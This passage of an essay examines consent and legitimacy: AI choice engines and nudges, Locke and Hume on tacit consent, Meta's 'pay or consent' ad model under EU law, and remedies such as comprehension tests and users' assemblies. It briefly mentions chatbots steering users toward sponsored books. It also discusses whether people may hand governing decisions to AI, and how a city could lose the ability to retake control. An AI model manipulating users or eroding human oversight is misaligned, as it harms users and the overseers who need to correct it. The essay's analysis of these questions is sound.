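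Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, adds that such help preserves autonomy and respects dignity, since people stay free to choose something else. But Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns that self-interested companies might use the same technology to exploit people's ignorance and biases, which is roughly what the chatbots with sponsored books did.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus accepts that people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face. He sees a dilemma in this, because people who refuse the help may become ineffective, while those who accept it may end up with priorities set by whoever designed the system, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

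Koralus asks who the assistant acts for. Sunstein had suggested that AI could improve health warnings on sugary drinks. The existing labels do little for people who struggle with self-control and mostly affect people who don't, many of whom dislike the labels. A personal assistant could show the warnings only to those who need them. But Koralus doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that confronts them with gruesome warnings they dislike. He concludes that the proposal makes sense only if someone other than the user controls the assistant.

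The objection goes too far, because people sometimes pay to be restrained. A woman who gives her partner the key to the sweet cupboard might install an assistant that warns her about sugar, if she could switch it off. The objection is much stronger when a government or an employer chooses the warnings and she can't remove them.

Koralus makes a better point about personalisation. People can discuss a label that everyone sees and campaign against it, but if one person sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they may never find out that anyone is influencing them. Schmidt's defence of government nudges relied on watchful citizens and campaign groups spotting and challenging each nudge. When every user gets a different nudge, they may all see only a general notice that their assistants contain nudges, which Koralus thinks would be as useless as a cookie banner.

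He would rather have assistants that help people examine their own reasons through open-ended questions, as Socrates did. He thinks this would also keep people learning from their decisions, which a system with a fixed picture of the world might prevent. The idea is attractive for major decisions such as choosing a career, but answering questions about every small purchase, such as toothpaste, would be exhausting. Questions also don't guarantee that users govern themselves, as the buyer who was never asked about sound discovered. A Socratic assistant would still need an owner with no stake in the answer, or a user who can see and change what it asks.

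Brendan McCord objects to even the best Choice Engine. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he argues that people develop judgement by using it, as Mill thought, and lose it if a system weighs all their options for them. They can always opt out, but after years of relying on the engine they may no longer be able to judge when they should. He cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work and 17 per cent lower on later exams taken without it.

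That study is about learning a subject, and most people would lose little if they forgot how to compare washing machines. The skill that matters here is noticing when an assistant has stopped acting in its user's interest. The e-book readers were already poor at this after a single conversation, so practice alone would not protect people. They also need someone independent to test the assistants.

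Decisions that change a person's life raise a different problem. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for a choice that transforms the person who makes it, can't be undone, and leaves her aware of the life she turned down. Suppose a school-leaver asks an assistant what to study. It predicts from her grades and income that she would do well in accounting, business or nursing, and she taps "nursing". If she has never worked out what she wants from her life, and nobody mentioned the subjects the assistant ruled out, she has mostly accepted its prediction, even though she formally made a momentous choice and it feels like one.

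The forecast may be good, and teenagers have always relied on parents and teachers who ruled things out for worse reasons. Someone without educated relatives may gain the most from the assistant. She also has more to lose if the advice is wrong, because a student with little money can rarely afford to start again. The assistant can't predict how nursing will change what she cares about, just as Holt couldn't have predicted what raising a child would be like.

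For headphones, it usually makes sense to let the assistant narrow the list before asking the user. For a degree, the order should be reversed. Before she lets the assistant recommend anything, the student could visit two or three departments, talk to people who regret their choice and people who don't, and ask the assistant which subjects it would have left out and why.

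## Judging claims that user consent makes a system legitimate

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that nobody comes under a government's authority without consenting to it. Very few people have ever sworn to obey their government, so Locke added that people can consent tacitly, by what they do. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways agrees to obey its laws while he is there. He thought that someone who has consented only tacitly can give up his land and leave, but that someone who has expressly joined a society is bound to it permanently.

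In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume rejected the argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard. Hume also argued that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. He thought most people believe they owe obedience to the government they were born under, whether or not they agree to it.

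Hume still thought people should obey governments, because society could not survive otherwise. Similarly, the ship's captain may have a good claim to give orders because somebody has to steer, but that claim doesn't come from the passengers' failure to jump overboard.

Silence is sometimes consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and their silence counts as agreement because they knew he was asking, had time to answer, and could have objected easily and without terrible consequences.

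Many terms of service treat continued use as acceptance. Suppose a photo storage company emails its users that it will start training AI on their pictures next month, and that anyone who keeps using the service accepts this. A user who never opened the email doesn't know the company asked. A user who read it can object only by leaving, which is easy if she joined last week and hard if she has stored ten years of family photos there. Some users who stay may have consented tacitly, but the company can't tell them apart from those who missed the email or found it too hard to leave.

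Meta's news site has carried a cookie notice that reads "By clicking or navigating the site, you agree to allow our collection" of information. The notice also points to a page about the available controls, so under its terms, a visitor who clicks through to find out how to refuse has already agreed. Visitors can leave a news site, so the ship is a poor comparison, but Meta cannot learn what a visitor wants from that click. As Levinson and Pozen explain, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not let companies infer consent from use or silence. It requires a statement or a clear affirmative action.

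### Meta's choice between paying and being tracked

In November 2023, Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to either pay a monthly subscription and see no ads, or use the apps free and let Meta use their personal data to target ads at them. This is much better than inferring consent from use, because Meta asked users and they answered. But someone who wanted neither to pay nor to be tracked could only leave.

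Defenders of such a system can point to a very high rate of agreement. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the privacy group NOYB claims that over 99 per cent of users consent under "pay or OK" models. NOYB calls this "fake consent". The figure covers such models in general, not Meta's users specifically.

Even if Meta's rate was that high, it would be weak evidence of how many people accept tracking. Imagine 100 users. One would pay to avoid tracking, 60 would not pay but would switch to a free version with less tracking, and 39 don't mind being tracked. If the only choices are to pay or consent, and nobody leaves, 99 consent. If the company adds the free version with less tracking, only 39 consent. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, so the first figure mostly measures how many people won't pay.

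On 23 April 2025, the European Commission decided that the choice Meta gave users broke the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms, and fined the company €200 million. The Act requires Meta to get valid consent before combining people's data across its services for advertising, and to give those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. Euronews (2026) reports that Meta's 2024 revenue was about €150 billion, so the fine was roughly half a day's revenue. The Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover, or about €15 billion on that revenue.

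Taylor Wessing describes two arguments in the decision. The first is that a paid service can't be equivalent to one that had always been free. The second is that users could not refuse freely, because they depend on Meta's platforms for their social and often working lives, and anyone who refused had to pay or risk isolation.

The first argument takes the free service people were used to as its baseline. Compared with that, a fee for privacy makes them worse off, so it looks like a penalty for refusing. Meta prefers a baseline on which nobody is entitled to its services. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), Tim Lamb, a vice president in Meta's legal department, points out that people may call telecoms, news and broadband essential without expecting them to be free. This is a fair reply to an argument from habit, which would treat a company more harshly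 because it once charged nothing. It is a weaker reply to the argument about dependence, because someone whose friends, customers and children's school all use Facebook has a poor alternative whatever the service used to cost.

Lamb's main legal argument is based on a ruling by the EU's highest court on 4 July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. He says the court declared that a dominant company can get valid consent by offering a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised ads. He also says the Commission wrongly treated the ruling as irrelevant. He adds that Meta is in effect the only company in Europe that can't offer this choice.

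The judgment partly supports Meta. The court said that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and that a dominant position does not by itself make consent invalid. But it also called dominance an important factor in deciding whether consent is free, and required the company to prove that it is. The court could not have approved Meta's subscription or its price, because Meta launched the subscription four months after the ruling. The court also ruled before the relevant duties under the Digital Markets Act applied. The judgment therefore shows that charging a fee can be lawful, but not that Meta's subscription is.

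The same consent screen can have different legal effects in different countries. In September 2025, Meta announced a choice between paying and personalised ads for the United Kingdom, where the Act does not apply. Taylor Wessing reports that the British data protection regulator approved the model with caveats. A user in London and a user in Paris might have the same income, friends and wishes, and give the same answer for the same reasons. A court can still treat their answers differently because the two legal systems differ on what Meta must offer, which neither user's answer can settle.

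### The free option with less tracking

Meta added a free option with "less personalised ads" in November 2024. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by the European federation of consumer groups, explains why few people may have found it. Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. Those who chose ads then read that they were "all set", although they had not yet been offered the choice between more and less personalised ads. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never reached that second choice.

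After the Commission's decision, Meta made small changes in June 2025 and larger ones in January 2026. *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (European Commission, 2025) announced the January version in advance as an "effective choice" for users between sharing all their data and sharing less. In a public summary of its compliance with the Act, Meta (2026) reports that everyone who picks ads must now choose between the two kinds of ads, and that from March 2026 users would no longer be able to dismiss the screens. A subscription costs €5.99 a month on a computer and €7.99 in the phone apps, with extra charges for further accounts.

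BEUC welcomes the removal of the "all set" screen but thinks most of the problems remain. The free option with less tracking still doesn't appear on the first screen. Personalised ads are probably preselected for people who already had them, so they have to act to change the setting. Meta describes the benefits of personalised ads and the drawbacks of the alternative, but doesn't mention the tracking behind either. BEUC also found that Meta had given no proof that it tested the screens for neutrality.

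Meta calls the choice on the new screen neutral and says that users are required to make it. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can force people to answer while ticking one answer for them. Meta could measure whether users follow the tick by randomly varying it.

The less personalised option also comes with ad breaks. BEUC argues that having less data about a user doesn't require Meta to interrupt her browsing. This is its most serious criticism, because the breaks change the option itself. If a user picks personalised ads to avoid interruptions, her choice is weak evidence that she accepts tracking.

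Lamb presents the low quality of the new option as a reason not to require it. He says that it uses almost 90 per cent less data, that people close its ads as "irrelevant" or "repetitive" almost 800 per cent more often, and that the ads lead to 70 per cent fewer purchases or other responses on Meta's own platforms. The importance of the 800 per cent increase depends on the starting rate, which he does not give. If users used to close one ad in 1,000, they now close about nine. The loss to advertisers may well be real, and small businesses would bear much of it. The Commission should weigh that loss, but it has no bearing on whether users who accepted tracking did so freely.

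There seems to be no public figure for how many people have chosen less personalised ads. Meta's summary describes the prices and screens for the ads choice but doesn't give one. The Commission said it would seek evidence on uptake once the option was in place. Companies have withheld similar figures before. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Markets Act Workshops* reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, "like other gatekeepers", declined to say how many users had agreed to let it combine their data. If a company relies on its users' consent to defend a system and knows the consent rate, it should have to publish that rate for each version of the screen.

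Meta appealed against the fine on 4 July 2025. According to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), it argues, among other things, that the Commission misjudged the subscription, misread the 2023 ruling and ignored the views of data protection authorities. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, reports that the appeal was still pending and that the Irish privacy regulator was still assessing the subscription model under the GDPR. A court ruling against the Commission that Euronews covered in June 2026 concerned whether Facebook Marketplace counts as a gatekeeper and did not decide this appeal.

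The decision covers only the original choice between paying and consenting, so even a defeat for Meta would not settle whether the January 2026 design is lawful. BEUC has asked the Commission to impose repeated penalties until Meta complies. Consumer groups' separate complaint about Meta's subscription, made in November 2023, was also unresolved in early 2026.

Suppose Meta loses its appeal, fixes every fault that BEUC found, and 70 per cent of users then choose personalised ads on a fair screen. Their consent would allow Meta to target ads at them, but it would not show that Meta should decide which alternatives exist, what they cost and how often ads interrupt users. In 2023 users had no way to add the free option to the screen, however many wanted it. It appeared because the Commission pressed for it, so a reviewer would be wrong to credit it to users' power to choose. The Commission's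 authority comes from legislation that courts can review, as Meta's appeal shows.

### Whether people may agree to be governed by AI

A dispute between AI companies in November 2026 raised a larger question about consent. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

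Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

According to these accounts, none of the three leaders publicly favours giving up human control, and they compete for the same customers, so each has a commercial reason to sound responsible. The dispute does not settle whether people could rightly hand decisions over if they agreed to it. Someone might argue that adults may hire a lawyer, follow a doctor's advice and elect a government, so they may choose to let an AI decide.

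Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing resembles the difference between permitting an act and justifying a standing power. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses where to go and can get out. But a series of tasks can add up to governing. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide which patient gets a hospital bed tonight. The system works well, so the city also lets it decide how many beds each hospital should have, and later how to divide the health budget. Each decision is a task, but by the end the system determines what options patients and doctors have.

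Before accepting a vote as authority for such a system, a judge would need to know who set the system's terms. The company that built it may have chosen its aims and may be able to change them with an update that nobody in the city voted on. The wording of the vote also matters, because residents who must choose between the AI system and a hospital service with year-long waiting lists may accept almost any terms. As in the school budget model, the worse the city lets its existing service become, the more power residents will agree to hand over.

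The next question is whether residents could take the power back. A contract may let the city cancel with six months' notice. That right is worth little if the city has dismissed everyone who knew how to allocate beds, or if its officials rely on the system's own reports to judge its performance. The city could keep a human team in practice by having it run the hospitals for one week in every ten. This would cost money and perhaps lead to worse decisions in those weeks, but without it the city might be unable to use its right to cancel.

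People who refuse are the hardest case for a claim based on consent. If 60 per cent of residents vote for the system and 40 per cent against, the system decides for all of them. Private choices can have a similar effect more slowly. A patient may be free to insist on a human doctor, but if most people switch to an AI, their choices may worsen her alternative by making the remaining human doctors expensive and hard to find.

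Children are in an even weaker position. Hume imagined that if each generation left all at once and another replaced it, as with silkworms and butterflies, the new generation could choose its own government. But people are born one at a time, into arrangements that others have already made. Someone born after the vote would be like the man who woke up on the ship, except that their own parents had agreed to the voyage.

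A defender can correctly reply that constitutions also bind people who voted against them or weren't yet born. That is why democracies also hold more elections, let courts overrule officials and allow people to campaign for changes. If an AI system stayed subject to these checks, as Amodei says AI should, they would do much more than the original vote to justify its power. Without them, the vote could not justify that power, for the same reason that a contract of permanent servitude does not justify holding someone who now wants to leave.

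Refusing to hand over tasks can also do harm. If the system allocates beds better than people do, some patients will die because the city delays using it. This can be a strong reason to use it for particular tasks, with a trained team ready to take over. That reason would be just as strong if nobody had voted, because it rests on saving lives.

### What would replace consent

Anyone who dismisses users' consent as worthless has to say who should decide instead. Levinson and Pozen think distrust of the alternatives is one reason American law relies so heavily on consent. If a government stopped asking people what they wanted done with their data, it would have to decide which uses to allow, and some of the people it protected would gladly have traded their data for free services. In the example of 100 users, a ban on personalised ads would take away an option that 39 of them don't mind and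 some may like.

Consent also gives each person a veto that she can use alone. A woman who doesn't want a company to read her messages can say no today, without persuading a majority of voters or getting an official's attention, and without giving either of them reasons she may prefer not to explain. Even poor-quality consent keeps some of this value. Levinson and Pozen describe economists who are optimistic about such consent because people want different terms, competition pushes companies towards terms customers like, and there is limited evidence that many firms abuse their contracts.

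Companies can also get better at asking for consent over time. Meta's consent screens in 2026 were fairer than those of 2023, even by BEUC's account.

These are good reasons to make companies ask before they act, but they don't show that asking is enough to justify what a company does. A veto over tracking protects a user who exercises it, but gives her no say over what else the company offers. The argument from competition is also weakest where consent is most doubtful, since a social network that everybody uses is unlikely to lose many users to a rival with better terms.

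### Making companies prove that people understood

The GDPR already requires consent to be informed. Levinson and Pozen report that the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi accept that its rules have not given consumers the power they were supposed to. Frischmann and Vardi want the law to require "demonstrably informed consent", an approach Frischmann has also advocated with Sarah Rajtmajer. The company would have to show that people understood what they were agreeing to. European law has already moved in this direction. BEUC cites a 2020 judgment in which the EU's highest court said a company must be able to prove that a customer had "actually read and digested" a clause.

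Suppose Meta had to ask each user a few questions before it could use her data for ads, such as "Does Meta use what you do on other companies' websites?" and "What will change if you choose less personalised ads?" If she answered wrongly, Meta would have to explain again, and it wouldn't have her consent until she understood. The proposal's greatest attraction is that it would give Meta a strong reason to write clearly, because vague screens would reduce agreement instead of increasing it as they do now. Existing disclosure rules reward companies for telling people things in a form they won't read.

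The proposal would require users to understand more than DeGrazia and Millum require of patients. A stricter standard for Meta may still be right, because a doctor has a duty to look after the patient, while Meta earns money from the user's answer.

The tests would also take time. Five minutes of questions for each of 100 services would add up to more than eight hours. People who read slowly or don't speak the language well would take longer, and some might give up on services they need. Companies would probably learn to coach users towards the right answers, as driving schools do. On the other hand, a company might make fewer requests for data if each one drove away some of its customers. The tests would work best for a small number of important permissions.

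A user in 2023 could have answered every question about how a system works correctly and still had only two options, to pay or to be tracked. Understanding also doesn't help a borrower in financial distress who knows that a payday loan is terrible but has no other way to pay his rent. A user whose feed trained her to like political arguments might pass a test on how the feed works and still like them. She also can't learn from the test what the company will change later, and passing it gives no say to the people whom her data helps the company profile.

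Understanding the request therefore fully removes one defect in consent, the company's advantage in knowing what it is asking for. Where that is the main problem, as it was with the osteopath who kept quiet about the danger, a test of understanding may be enough to make consent valid.

### Five remedies and what each would change

Levinson and Pozen sort responses to the failure of consent into four strategies. Lawmakers can lower the standard for consent, stop relying on it, strengthen the rules that protect it, or change the conditions in which people give it. A fifth possibility is for users to give or refuse consent as a group, through an assembly.

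| Remedy | Main cost | Control over options that it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | People are stuck with terms they never understood or could not refuse | None |
| Replace consent with rules | Some people lose a deal they wanted, and officials may choose badly | What is on offer |
| Strengthen the rules for consent | Time and effort, often for small gains | Mostly how the setter presents the options |
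| Change background conditions | Slow and politically difficult, and group deals override some individuals | The fallback and the setter's lasting power |
| Hold a users' assembly | Members' time, and a minority that loses | What is on offer, if members can write proposals |

Courts lower the standard for consent when they enforce terms that nobody reads. They have a practical reason, since companies could not rely on their contracts if customers could escape any they hadn't understood. American criminal courts depend on low standards even more. In 1970, Chief Justice Warren Burger said that the system could function only if about 90 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty. But the fact that requiring better consent is impractical is only a reason to enforce an agreement, not evidence that the agreement is good, so a company that benefits from the low standard can't also cite its customers'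 clicks as proof that they approve of its power.

Replacing consent with rules changes the options directly. A legislature can ban some uses of data regardless of what people click, or give technology companies a legal duty to act in their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers must. Levinson and Pozen think the case for relying on consent is weakest where people value it mainly as a means to something else and it repeatedly fails to achieve that, as in data privacy. In contrast, a law of sex or contract that did without consent would lose its point. This test is sensible, though people will disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Someone who regards control of her personal information as part of running her own life will not see it merely as a means to avoiding harm.

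The GDPR and comprehension tests belong to the third strategy. Levinson and Pozen mainly object that better rules for asking leave the surrounding inequality in place. A rule that requires a clear "yes" to sex may prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't help a woman who says yes while wishing her circumstances allowed her to refuse. Such rules can occasionally change the options themselves. The Digital Markets Act made Meta add an option because it defines valid consent partly by the kind of alternative a company must offer.

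Levinson and Pozen call the fourth strategy, changing background conditions, the "first-best" solution. Governments can weaken the stronger party, for example with competition rules, or strengthen the weaker one, for example by supporting unions. Either would improve many agreements at once. But strengthening a group can mean overriding the choices of some of its members, which Levinson and Pozen call a "consent–consent tradeoff". A union bargains better if every worker it represents has to pay for it, including those who would rather not. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled that public-sector unions could not charge workers who had not agreed to pay. The ruling protected those workers' individual consent but reduced what the whole workforce could win together.

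An assembly involves the same trade-off. It might consist of 100 users, chosen at random and paid for their time, who hear from the company and its critics and then decide which terms the rest will see. Its members could study the terms far more closely than ordinary users will, and bargain over things that no single user can change. Users who disagreed with the result would still have to live with it, unless they kept an individual right to refuse. Random selection can also miss small groups. If 1 per cent of users have a disability that the terms affect, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that an assembly of 100 will include none of them, so the organisers should reserve places for them.

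Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on changes that included ending the voting system, and 88 per cent of them voted against. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding vote needed roughly 300 million participants. The company, which had written both the proposal and the rule for rejecting it, went ahead with the changes.

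An assembly would do better with fewer members and a binding decision, but only if it could also propose its own terms. If Meta had asked one to approve or reject "pay or consent" in 2023, with the old system as the fallback, its members would have been in the same position as the voters with the school budget. An assembly that could write its own proposals might have put the free option with less tracking on the first screen, asked Meta to open its accounts to justify the subscription price, and rejected the ad breaks. Meta would have had good reason to resist, because it would no longer have set the options alone.
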